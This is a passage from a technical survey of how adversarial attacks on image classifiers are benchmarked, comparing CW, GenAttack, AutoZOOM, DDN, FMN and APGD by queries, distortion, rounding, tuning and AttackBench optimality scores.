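A curve of success against queries avoids most of these choices. It has the same form as the success curve for perturbation limits, with the number of queries up to the first success in place of the distance. For the ten images above, it gives:

| Query limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 40% |

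If there is no room for a plot, a table like this with three or four query limits is nearly as good. The perturbation limit has to stay the same along the whole curve.

For GenAttack, one run per image up to the largest query limit produces the whole curve. The attack's mutation settings depend on how often the search has stalled, not on how many queries remain, so stopping a run early gives the same result as running it with a lower limit.

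That doesn't work for the CW attack. Carlini's script may run 10,000 iterations at its starting value of c, which is usually far too small to succeed, so a run that stops after a few thousand propagations will usually have found nothing, even on an easy image. Each limit needs its own settings, with fewer search steps and fewer iterations. Cinà and colleagues, for example, changed the settings so that the whole search fits into their limit of 2,000 propagations.

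For minimum-norm attacks, the vertical axis can show the median distortion instead of the success rate. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots its L2 results this way for every combination of model and attack. It omits the line where an attack succeeded on fewer than half the images, because the median over all images is undefined there.

### Unequal tuning

Authors usually know their own attack well and have tried many settings for it, but they often run the baselines with default settings. Part of the reported improvement may therefore come from tuning.

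Query counts can depend heavily on a single setting. When Tu and colleagues raised ZOO's starting weight on misclassification from 0.1 to 10, its mean query count on MNIST fell from 35,738 to 13,325, though distortion rose somewhat. They calculated every percentage reduction against ZOO's slowest setting. The best version of AutoZOOM needed 510 queries, 70 times fewer than ZOO at 0.1 but only 26 times fewer than ZOO at 10. They list results for every setting, so readers can make the fairer comparison.

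Some baselines are also more sensitive to their settings than others. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) proposes an attack with one setting and compares it with Bandits, which has at least five. It tests three values of the new attack's setting and three values of each of three Bandits settings, and finds that success rates and query counts vary more for Bandits. This is an advantage of the new attack, but it also means a careless choice of settings would make Bandits look much worse than it is.

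In the GenAttack paper, Alzantot and colleagues tested several population sizes and mutation rates for their own attack, but took ZOO's settings from the code by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Those settings suit ZOO's original goal of matching the CW attack's distortion rather than succeeding with as few queries as possible.

Using default settings for every attack is consistent but not necessarily fair, because defaults differ between libraries. Cinà and colleagues found that one library starts the APGD attack from five random points, while the original code uses one. The extra starts used up the allowed propagations before the attack could try smaller perturbation limits, so this strong attack ranked among the worst.

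A fairer procedure is to give each attack the same number of trial configurations, choose the best one by the same measure and use separate images for the final test. This takes more work per baseline, so it may mean including fewer baselines. Carlini and colleagues recommend that trade for evaluations of defences, preferring a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar, unadapted attacks. They also recommend reporting the settings, especially the number of iterations.

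### Running time

Carlini and Wagner withheld exact running times because they had optimised some attacks more than others, and they wrote that "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". The differences were large enough to justify the decision. Their L2 attack could process hundreds of images at once on a GPU, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they had not done the same for their L0 and L-infinity attacks. Among the older attacks, their version of the fast gradient sign method ran in parallel and JSMA didn't.

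But ignoring time hides differences that matter to users. In Cinà and colleagues' L2 tests on CIFAR-10, APGD used about a quarter fewer propagations than DDN, the L2 attack that avoids the search for c, but took 2.5 times as long. Suya and colleagues compared two transfer attacks. One was slightly weaker after the same number of iterations but stronger after the same amount of time, because it ran almost twice as fast.

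Query counts can also mislead about time, because a GPU processes large batches more efficiently. ZOO sends 256 images at once and GenAttack about six. ZOO took about 260 minutes to run 20,000 iterations on Inception v3 with a GTX 1080 Ti, or roughly 330 queries per second. GenAttack without its ImageNet changes handled only about 50 per second on the same type of card, based on its reported time. At these rates, ZOO's median successful attack on ImageNet would take a little over two hours and GenAttack's three or four minutes. GenAttack would therefore be about 40 times faster, although it uses about 240 times fewer queries.

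When an attack queries a remote service, waiting for responses may take longer than any local computation. For tests on one's own model, a fair comparison of running times uses the same machine for both attacks, with no other jobs running, and the batch size that suits each attack. It also includes the time spent on failed images, because otherwise an attack that gives up on hard images after an hour would look faster than it is.

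## Post-processing and the moment of measurement

An attack's query count and distortion both depend on when the experimenter records them. The CW attack keeps reducing the distortion after it first succeeds, while GenAttack stops at its first success, so their final distortions are not directly comparable.

A few extra queries can narrow this difference. In the two-pixel example, GenAttack returned the change (−0.30, −0.29). An experimenter can scale that change down, using binary search to find the smallest factor that still fools the model. That factor is about 0.971, which lowers the L-infinity distortion from 0.300 to 0.291 and the L2 distortion from 0.417 to 0.405. The best possible values are 0.286 and 0.400, so about ten queries remove more than half of the excess distortion.

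### GenAttack against AutoZOOM and NES

Alzantot and colleagues compare GenAttack with two other score-based attacks that appeared at about the same time. All three target Inception v3, and the query counts are medians.

| Attack | Queries | Per-pixel L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 0.00023 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 0.00081 | 0.75 |
| NES | 14,737 | 0.00019 | 0.05 |

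AutoZOOM has a second stage that reduces the distortion after its first success. Alzantot and colleagues write that this stage takes many more queries, so they measured all three attacks at first success. This avoids counting queries for a step that GenAttack doesn't have, but it also leaves out the reduction in distortion that those queries produce. The two attacks are also solving different problems, because GenAttack has to find an image within an L-infinity distance of 0.05, while AutoZOOM's first success can be at any distance. A first success at a distance of 0.75, for example, would not count as a success for GenAttack.

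The number of queries an attack needs for its first success means little without a perturbation limit. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced NES and a variant for models that return only their top classes. The variant starts from a real image of the target class and moves it towards the original image in small steps. It would therefore succeed on its first query if there were no limit, but it needed a median of 49,624 queries to succeed within an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

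The comparison with NES is fairer because both attacks have the same limit and stop at the first success. GenAttack's median query count is 25% lower in the table. However, the NES paper reports a success rate of 99.2% and a median of 11,550 queries for the same network, limit and type of target. Against that median, GenAttack's lead would be only 4%. Alzantot and colleagues don't explain where their NES median of 14,737 comes from. A 4% difference could easily be due to chance, since the NES paper used 1,000 images and the GenAttack paper 100. The lead would also disappear if GenAttack's query count included the elite's repeat evaluations, which would raise its median to about 13,300.

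### AutoZOOM before and after shrinking

AutoZOOM estimates gradients along random directions instead of single pixels. It queries the model at the current image and at a nearby point in a random direction, then uses the difference between the two outputs to estimate the slope. This takes two queries per iteration, compared with 256 for ZOO. The search runs in a smaller space, as with GenAttack's reduced grid, but a neural network trained on other images turns the result into full-sized noise.

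After its first success, AutoZOOM resets the weight on misclassification to its starting value and then halves it at regular intervals, so distance from the original image gets increasing relative weight. It can also average its gradient estimate over several directions, which uses one query per direction plus one for the current image. At the end, it returns the least distorted successful image.

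Tu and colleagues show the shrinking stage itself only as a plot, in which averaging over more than four directions brings little further gain. But they do give the mean number of queries needed to get below a set distortion. The results for targeted attacks are:

| Dataset | Starting weight | Queries to first success | Per-pixel L2 at first success | L2 threshold | Queries to reach threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
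| MNIST | 1 | 730 | 0.00413 | 0.004 | 1,971 |
| MNIST | 10 | 510 | 0.00467 | 0.004 | 4,855 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 332 | 0.00101 | 0.0015 | 346 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 259 | 0.00115 | 0.0015 | 991 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 13,525 | 0.000136 | 0.0002 | 14,915 |

The number of extra queries needed to shrink the perturbation varies widely. On ImageNet, reaching the threshold takes only 10% more queries than the first success, mainly because the average image is already below the threshold by then. On MNIST with a starting weight of 10, it takes almost ten times as many queries as the first success.

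The distortion that Alzantot and colleagues list for AutoZOOM on ImageNet is also doubtful. Their figure of 0.00081 is six times the 0.000136 that Tu and colleagues report at the same moment. Neither paper defines "per-pixel L2" precisely, and the two may have used different versions or settings. If the measure is the same, AutoZOOM's first successes in its own paper have less L2 distortion than GenAttack's, and GenAttack's average of 0.00023 would exceed the threshold of 0.0002. GenAttack would still have a much smaller L-infinity distortion, which it limits and AutoZOOM doesn't.

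Counting queries only up to the first success can also exaggerate an improvement. In untargeted attacks on MNIST, a version of AutoZOOM without the neural network needed a mean of 99 queries to first success, while ZOO needed 7,857, or about 80 times as many. To get below the distortion threshold, AutoZOOM needed 693 queries and ZOO needed 12,393, or about 18 times as many. On ImageNet the ratio fell from 160 to 72, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly changed.

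### Rounding to whole pixel values

Attacks usually treat pixels as continuous numbers, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The next table converts the CW attack's mean L2 distortions into the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

| Dataset | L2, easiest target | Grey levels per value | L2, random target | Grey levels per value |
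|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 12 | 1.76 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.5 |

Rounding hardly matters on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.17 is an average change of about 0.003 per value, less than one grey level. On ImageNet, the average is even smaller. Rounding removes any change of less than half a level, so it can erase much of the perturbation.

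*Walking on the Edge* (2019) compares attacks with and without rounding. The results barely differ on MNIST, but on ImageNet the CW attack succeeds less often when it has to produce whole-number pixel values. Rounding is most likely to undo an attack when the image lies just past the boundary between two classes, which is where a good minimum-norm attack puts it. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) describes the same problem on ResNet-18, a network so easy to fool that an attack needs only a tiny change, part of which rounding destroys.

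The two-pixel example shows how this happens. The CW solution (0.36, 0.38) corresponds to grey levels of 91.8 and 96.9, which round to 92 and 97. The margin at those values is +0.004, so the model returns the original class and the attack has failed. (The original pixel of 0.7 lies halfway between two levels, but that doesn't affect the calculation.)

Carlini and Wagner round every result and, if rounding makes the attack fail, repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. In the example, lowering the first pixel from 92 to 91 brings the margin to −0.008 and raises the L2 distortion only from 0.400 to 0.402. They report that the search never failed and that all their success rates include this step.

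Carlini and Wagner don't report how much computation the repair takes. On CIFAR-10, testing every value one level up and one level down would take 6,144 forward passes to choose a single change. A white-box attack can avoid most of these by using the gradient to choose promising pixels, but for a score-based attack, each test would count as a query. Leaving out this figure doesn't affect a table of distances, but a comparison that limits the number of propagations should include those used in the repair.

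*DMS* (2024) proposes a repair that needs less computation. It uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, with a second step for images where this fails. In the two-pixel example, lower values reduce the margin, so both pixels round down, to 91 and 96. The rounded image fools the model without any search, at an L2 distortion of 0.405.

Rounding also affects GenAttack, even though its changes are much larger. GenAttack stops as soon as the target class has the highest score, perhaps by a very small margin, so rounding can reverse the result. Rounding can also push the perturbation over its limit. A limit of 0.05 equals 12.75 grey levels, so a pixel changed by the full amount rounds to 13 levels, or 0.051. Setting the limit to 12/255 avoids this.

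For L-infinity attacks, rounding can hide differences between methods. The smallest possible change to a saved image is one level, or 0.0039. On ImageNet with the easiest target, Carlini and Wagner report a mean of 0.004 for their L-infinity attack and for both gradient sign methods. All three are at or very near this minimum, so we can't use this result to rank them.

Published distortions aren't always comparable. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that many papers measure distortion on rounded images, but others don't state whether they do. An attack measured before rounding has an unfair advantage over one measured afterwards, especially on large images.

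### The best image and the last one

An attack can also find an adversarial example and then lose it. With κ = 0, the CW attack's descent ends close to the class boundary, where the misclassification term pushes the image across and the distance term pulls it back. The last image may therefore fail to fool the model even if many earlier ones succeeded. Carlini's script avoids this by keeping the successful image closest to the original, but not all attack software does this.

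*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) reports the error in the PGD (projected gradient descent) implementations of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. PGD is a fixed-limit attack that takes gradient steps and moves the image back inside the limit after each one. These implementations returned the last image even if it no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had.

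The paper proposes six automatic tests, each for a different way in which a gradient-based attack can fail:

| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Compute it at the original image | Treat the faulty component as the identity when computing gradients |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | See whether the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 nearby points | Average over many random draws |
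| The attack returns the last image | See whether an earlier image fooled the model when the last one didn't | Keep the best image |
| The attack stops too early | See whether the last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | See whether its images fool a simplified model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
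| The search gets stuck | See whether the attack fails even without a perturbation limit | Change the loss function |

The experimenter runs the first two tests on a few images before the attack and the next three after it. If the attack still fails for no apparent reason, the experimenter runs the last test. Pintor and colleagues point out that passing all six tests doesn't prove that a stronger attack would also fail.

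The tests covered seven published defences, with 100 images for each. In the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, the model had 67% accuracy under attack. On 23% of the images, the attack had found an adversarial example and discarded it. Keeping those examples would by itself lower the accuracy to about 44%. With averaged gradients and more iterations as well, accuracy fell to 9%.

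For a defence that transforms images at random, the original accuracy under attack was 32%, and the attack had discarded an adversarial example on 33% of images. Nearly every image that seemed to withstand the attack had therefore fooled the model at some point. But some of these successes may have been due to chance, as with total variance minimisation, so the best image needs the same repeated check before it counts as a success.

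Which image is "best" depends on the attack. For a minimum-norm attack, it is the image closest to the original that fools the model. For a fixed-limit attack, Pintor and colleagues choose the successful image with the lowest loss, the one the model misclassifies most confidently. That image is likely to survive rounding, but it may be further from the original than necessary.

### A fair procedure

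A comparison can treat both kinds of attack fairly by measuring them twice and giving them the same post-processing:

1. Run every attack with the same query limit. Record the number of queries and the distortion at first success, counting only images within the perturbation limit if there is one.
2. Let attacks that shrink their own results continue until the query limit, and keep the best image found.
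3. Apply the same shrinking step to the best image from every attack, and add its queries to the total. Reserve enough queries for this step.
4. Round each candidate image before testing it, so that the shrinking step can't end on an image that works only before rounding.
5. Save the final image in a lossless format such as PNG, load it again, classify it and measure its distortion.
6. Report the results at first success and at the end.

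The binary search used above on GenAttack's result is a suitable shrinking step because it needs only the predicted class and works with any attack. It finds the factor to within 0.1% in ten queries. Ten more queries are negligible next to the 11,081 that GenAttack uses on ImageNet, but they would add 20% to the 50 that RIBA typically needs on CIFAR-10.

The binary search can't change the direction of a perturbation, so it mainly helps attacks that find a good direction but go too far along it. GenAttack could use its remaining queries better by lowering its perturbation limit and continuing from the current population. That would be a modified attack, so its results should appear separately.

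### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose that, on the two-pixel model, attack A changes only the second pixel, while attack B changes both pixels in the most efficient direction but goes too far.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Change at first success | (0, −0.52) | (−0.36, −0.48) |
| Queries at first success | 40 | 60 |
| L2 at first success | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| Queries after shrinking | 50 | 70 |
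| L2 after shrinking and rounding | 0.500 | 0.405 |

At first success, attack A has used fewer queries and has the smaller distortion. After the same ten-query shrinking step is applied to both, attack A has still used fewer queries, but attack B has the smaller distortion. At an L2 limit of 0.45, only attack B would succeed. A paper that reported results only at first success would give readers no reason to choose attack B.

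In the AutoZOOM results, which setting needs fewer queries sometimes depends on when the queries are counted. On MNIST, a starting weight of 10 reaches first success in fewer queries than a weight of 1 (510 against 730), but it needs more than twice as many to reach the distortion threshold (4,855 against 1,971). The larger weight moves the image across the class boundary quickly but leaves more distortion to remove.

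The ranking of AutoZOOM's two ways of generating noise also reverses between first success and the distortion threshold. On CIFAR-10 with a starting weight of 10, AutoZOOM needs 259 queries to first success when a neural network generates the noise and 624 when it simply enlarges a small grid. To reach the distortion threshold, it needs 991 queries with the network and 835 with simple enlargement. Tu and colleagues suggest that the network version also reduced the distortion on some difficult images where the other version couldn't, which would raise its mean query count. But there were only about six such images among 450 attacks, and each would have needed more than 10,000 queries to account for the whole difference. The network probably speeds up the first success but slows the later reduction in distortion somewhat, at least with this starting weight.

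## How the Carlini and Wagner attack ranks under an equal limit

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares the CW attack with later white-box attacks, giving each the same number of propagations. It covers 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and scores each by how close it comes to the smallest distortion any of them found. The CW attack does nearly as well as the best attacks on an undefended model but falls well behind on some defended ones.

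### How AttackBench works

The implementations come from six software libraries and from the original code of the attacks' inventors. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues attacked the whole test set on five models:

- **Undefended:** an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.
- **Certified:** a model whose training allows a mathematical proof that some predictions are safe from small changes.
- **Calibrated:** a model trained on adversarial examples with a method meant to protect against unfamiliar attacks as well.
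- **k-Winners-Take-All:** the defence described above, which makes gradients hard to use.
- **Augmented:** a model trained on adversarial examples with augmented data.

On ImageNet, they used 5,000 images and four models, one undefended and three trained on adversarial examples.

Each attack could use 2,000 propagations per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps, and the benchmark kept the closest adversarial example found. The benchmark ran each fixed-limit attack at ten perturbation limits to find small distortions, first doubling or halving the limit and then using binary search. The ten runs shared the 2,000 propagations, so each had about 100 gradient steps.

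Cinà and colleagues used default settings wherever they could, but they had to shorten the CW attack to fit the limit. If nine search steps share 1,000 gradient steps, each search step gets about 111 gradient steps, roughly 1% of the default in Carlini's script.

### The optimality score

Let r(ε) be the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when the attack has a perturbation limit of ε. This is one minus the success curve, so a better attack has a smaller area A under r. For comparison, AttackBench builds an imaginary best attack by taking the smallest distance that any implementation found for each image. The smallest limit at which this best attack fools the model on every image is ε₀, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. The local optimality of an attack on one model is:

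ξ = (r(0) · ε₀ − A) / (r(0) · ε₀ − A*)

Here A* is the area for the best attack, and r(0) · ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. An attack therefore scores 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀ and 100% if it matches the best distance on every image. Global optimality is the average local score over all the models.

The area is easy to calculate by hand. It equals the mean distance over all images, with failures and distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and two attacks find these distances:

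| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | fails | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Area | 2.125 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Local optimality | 94% | 85% | 100% |

Attack A gets the higher score even though it failed on one image. That image is the hardest one and sets ε₀ at 4, so failing on it lowers attack A's score no more than succeeding at a distance of 4 lowers attack B's.

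One more image can reverse this ranking. If both attacks find a fifth adversarial example at a distance of 20, ε₀ rises to 20 and the failure lowers the score more. Attack A's score falls to 77% and attack B's rises to 98%. The score therefore depends partly on the hardest image in the test set, and a gap of three points doesn't mean that the distances differ by 3%.

### L2 results on CIFAR-10

The table shows local optimality for the CW attack and three of the strongest competing attacks: DDN (the L2 attack that avoids the search for c), FMN and APGD. For each attack, the table uses one of the implementations with the highest average. The second column gives the highest score that any of the 42 L2 implementations reached on each model.

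| Model | Highest score | DDN | APGD | FMN | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| Certified | 88.7 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 85.2 | 58.2 |
| Calibrated | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 93.7 | 81.3 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95.8 | 83.2 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| Augmented | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
| Average | – | 92.9 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 81.8 |

The averages for DDN, APGD and FMN match the global scores that Cinà and colleagues publish. They list global scores only for the best and worst attacks, so the 81.8 for CW was calculated from the appendix. That score would put CW about 15th among the 42 implementations.

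Most of the 11-point gap between CW and DDN comes from two models. On the calibrated model, the gap is probably due to the implementation, because the CleverHans version of CW scores 95.2 there. On the certified model, no version scores above 60.3. Choosing the best version for each model would raise CW's average to 85.2, and the certified model would then account for about three quarters of the remaining gap.

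The certified model is also unusual in that it seems to misclassify about 61% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An implementation that made a single forward pass, and so can't have altered any image, still has a 61% success rate on it. The model's result counts for a fifth of the average, but it is weak evidence of how CW would perform on a more accurate classifier.

### Differences between implementations of CW

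The five L2 versions of CW differ from one another almost as much as strong attacks differ from weak ones. The next table gives each version's local optimality, with its success rate at any distance in brackets.

| Model | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0 (100%) | 95.8 (100%) | 95.5 (100%) | 84.8 (99.5%) | 65.3 (100%) |
| Certified | 58.2 (88.1%) | 58.3 (99.6%) | 44.0 (76.3%) | 46.6 (71.5%) | 60.3 (73.1%) |
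| Calibrated | 81.3 (100%) | 77.0 (100%) | 95.2 (100%) | 88.6 (99.4%) | 44.8 (100%) |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.0 (94.8%) | 67.3 (99.3%) | 61.2 (59.8%) | 58.0 (36.9%) | 69.3 (51.4%) |
| Augmented | 94.4 (99.9%) | 94.4 (100%) | 95.5 (99.2%) | 68.8 (61.2%) | 84.4 (72.9%) |
| Average (calculated) | 81.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Part of the spread comes from the number of passes. On the undefended model, AdvLib's version made 999 forward and 999 backward passes, while ART's made 475 forward and 1,524 backward. ART's is presumably one of the versions that need extra backward passes for each step, so it could take at most about half as many steps as AdvLib's.

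TorchAttacks' version, by contrast, left four fifths of its propagations unused, making only 201 passes of each kind on the undefended model. It almost certainly stops early when progress slows. Foolbox's version also seems to stop early, after 780 passes of each kind on the undefended model and 301 on k-Winners-Take-All. Early stopping saves time in a long run, but it can end a short run before the attack has reduced the distortion.

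The scores of versions that often fail are less reliable, because some of these scores don't fit the formula. The k-Winners-Take-All model misclassifies about 34.5% of the images without any attack. ART's version of CW has a success rate of 36.9% on this model, so it fooled the model on only about 2% more of the images. Its score should be close to zero, but the appendix lists it as 58.0. The implementation that made one forward pass scores 56.1 on the same model. So the scores for CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks are probably too high on the models where they fail on about a quarter of the images or more. AdvLib's average is more reliable, since its success rate is at least 88% on every model.

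FMN's results also depend on the library. It averages 90.8 in AdvLib but 53.9 in Foolbox, a difference more than three times the gap between CW and DDN. Anyone who reports beating "the CW attack" or "FMN" should name the library and version, and check on the undefended model that their baseline performs as well as another implementation.

### The L-infinity version

The L-infinity version of CW did much worse than the L2 attack. AttackBench includes two implementations:

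| Model | AdvLib | ART | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.0 | 42.3 | 56.2 |
| Certified | 77.0 | 69.2 | 84.1 |
| Calibrated | 0.6 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 81.4 | 57.9 | 51.8 |
| Augmented | 94.9 | 81.1 | 60.3 |
| Average | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

Both averages are about the same as that of the single-step fast gradient sign method, which used only about 60 propagations even with a search over step sizes. The best L-infinity attack, a version of APGD that tries several target classes and keeps the closest result, scored 97.6. ART's version of CW was also the slowest of the 33 L-infinity implementations on every model.

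AdvLib's score of 0.6 on the calibrated model is especially odd because the attack succeeded on every image. It must have found almost all its adversarial examples at distances too large to count toward the score. It stopped after 307 forward passes, so early stopping may again be the cause.

An older comparison suggests the method itself can do better. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses Reluplex, a program that can prove that no closer adversarial example exists, to find the true minimum distortion for some images of digits. Excluding images on which the proof didn't finish, the CW attack's L-infinity distortion was within 11.6% of that minimum on average. For the digit 9 on an adversarially trained network, the true minimum was 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's result. The distances were still much closer to the minimum than AttackBench's scores might suggest,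 so a low score under a short limit doesn't show that a well-run L-infinity version is as weak as a single gradient step.

### How the stronger attacks work

DDN, FMN and APGD keep the perturbation within a set distance instead of adding a distance penalty to the loss, so there is no trade-off weight c to tune.

DDN changes the distance as it goes. It was introduced in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, and each step works like this:

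1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a chosen length and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image fools the model, reduce the allowed distance by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly that distance and clip the pixels to the valid range.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient always points the same way, so only the distance has to change. It starts at 1, rises to 1.05 and then falls until it reaches 0.396 at step 20, where the model gives the original class again. The attack then alternates between success and failure. An increase of 5% followed by a decrease of 5% lowers the distance by 0.25%, so the successful distances slowly shrink. At step 51 the distance is 0.401, compared with the true minimum of 0.4. The CW attack has to run a full descent for each of several values of c to reach the same answer.

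Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to other distances in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Their attack, FMN, uses the logit margin and lets the perturbation be shorter than the allowed distance. Until it first succeeds, it estimates the remaining distance by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the L2 estimate is 2/5 = 0.4, which is the true minimum. For L-infinity, FMN measures the gradient by summing its absolute values, which gives 2/(3 + 4) = 0.286, also the true minimum. Real networks aren't linear, so FMN then adjusts the distance up and down as DDN does, but with smaller and smaller changes.

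APGD is a fixed-limit attack that adapts its step size to the number of iterations available. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that APGD keeps improving after projected gradient descent with a fixed step size has levelled off. APGD needs AttackBench's search over perturbation limits to produce small distortions, but its L2 average equals DDN's.

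Cinà and colleagues point out that most of the top attacks shrink or adapt their steps during the run and normalise or project the gradient, so that its original size doesn't determine the size of the step. Adam, which the CW attack uses, appears only occasionally among them. These differences are a plausible explanation for the ranking, but the evidence comes from comparing whole attacks. A direct test would add one feature at a time to the CW attack.

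The results also support Carlini and Wagner's decision to avoid cross-entropy, at least for some attacks. On ImageNet under L-infinity, AdvLib's APGD scores 97.0 using a loss based on differences between logits, while the original code scores 39.1 using cross-entropy. DDN does well with cross-entropy, probably because it uses only the direction of the gradient and controls the distance separately.

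### Whether a longer run closes the gap

A reader could object that AttackBench's limit suits the newer attacks. DDN and FMN commonly run for about 1,000 steps, which is what 2,000 propagations allow, while the CW attack was designed for tens of thousands. Rony and Pintor, who helped build the benchmark, also helped invent two of its top attacks, Rony as first author of the DDN paper and Pintor as first author of the FMN paper. These facts don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to look at comparisons that gave the CW attack more time.

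The DDN paper has the best comparison. It ran the CW attack with nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, stopping a step early if progress stalled. It also ran a short version with 100 iterations, using a fixed c and a learning rate that were both tuned for each dataset. The table gives the mean L2 distortion in untargeted attacks on undefended models, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

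| Dataset | CW, 100 steps | CW, full length | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.592 (99.4%) | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.173 (99.8%) | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.986 | 0.469 | 0.383 (99.6%) | 0.362 |

When run at full length, the CW attack produces 2% less distortion than DDN on MNIST and 4% more on CIFAR-10, so the objection is largely right for these two datasets. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over all nine wrong classes, the CW attack produces slightly less distortion than DDN (0.280 compared with 0.287). DDN's images had to have whole-number pixel values, which probably raises its distortion a little.

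On ImageNet, a long run halves the CW attack's distortion to 0.469, which is still 30% above DDN's. Part of that gap may come from how the attack was run. Carlini and Wagner reported a mean distortion of 0.32 on the same network, lower than either result here, when they kept the easiest of 100 target classes. But they used different images, and trying 100 targets takes far more computation than one untargeted run, so we can conclude only that the CW attack can find closer examples than 0.469 suggests.

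The paper's targeted ImageNet results are less useful. They show a mean of 0.84 for DDN and 0.96 for the CW attack, but the CW figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so the two attacks were probably tested on different images and target classes.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the full CW attack averaged 21,309 gradient steps and took more than 35 hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, while DDN took about 10 minutes with 100 steps and 99 minutes with 1,000. *Walking on the Edge* argues that iterative attacks can always find better solutions given more time. In these tests, DDN is clearly the better choice when time is short, but the CW attack is still competitive on small images when more time is available.

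Results on defended models are more mixed. On a CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, the mean distortion was 0.691 for the full CW attack and 0.673 for DDN. On their MNIST model, it was 2.08 for CW and 1.84 for DDN, a gap that more time did not close, although DDN failed on 0.4% of the images.

In the FMN paper, Pintor and colleagues also tested an MNIST model by Madry and colleagues, but with a much shorter CW run. They allowed CW nine search steps of 250 iterations each but measured the result after 1,000 queries, when it had completed only four steps unless some ended early. Its median distortion was 4.22, compared with 1.71 for DDN and 1.23 for FMN. In the DDN paper, the full-length CW attack had a median of 2.11. If the two papers used the same model, the longer run halved CW's median distortion, but FMN still reached a much lower one in only 1,000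 iterations.

On the three defended CIFAR-10 models in the FMN paper, the difference depended mostly on tuning. Pintor and colleagues tried several configurations of each attack and summarised the results in two ways. The table shows the median L2 distortion in untargeted attacks:

| Model | Tuning | CW | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | per image | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Madry and colleagues | one setting for all | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
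| Carmon and colleagues | per image | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Carmon and colleagues | one setting for all | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Rony and colleagues | per image | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Rony and colleagues | one setting for all | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When each image gets its own best setting, the CW attack is at most 10% behind FMN. With one setting for all images, it is about 30% behind DDN on two of the three models. A short CW run can therefore find good solutions on CIFAR-10, but it depends much more on the right starting c and step size. AttackBench used one setting for everything, which is realistic for most users but puts the CW attack at a disadvantage.

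The CW attack can also improve on DDN's result when the two are combined. On Madry and colleagues' MNIST model, DDN alone left 69.9% accuracy at an L2 limit of 1.5. Accuracy fell to 67.3% when each image was scored by the closest adversarial example that DDN, the CW attack or DeepFool found. DeepFool was much weaker on this model, so most of the improvement probably came from the CW attack. No implementation in AttackBench reached a global score of 100%, so Cinà and colleagues recommend combining attacks.

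Newer attacks don't rank first on every model. ALMA, from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), had a lower L2 distortion than DDN on all three ImageNet models in that paper, by 7% to 44% with 100 steps. In AttackBench, ALMA ties for first place on the undefended CIFAR-10 model with a score of 98.9, but scores 62.5 on the calibrated model and 37.6 on k-Winners-Take-All. Its average of 76.0 is lower than that of AdvLib's CW.

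### What AttackBench leaves out

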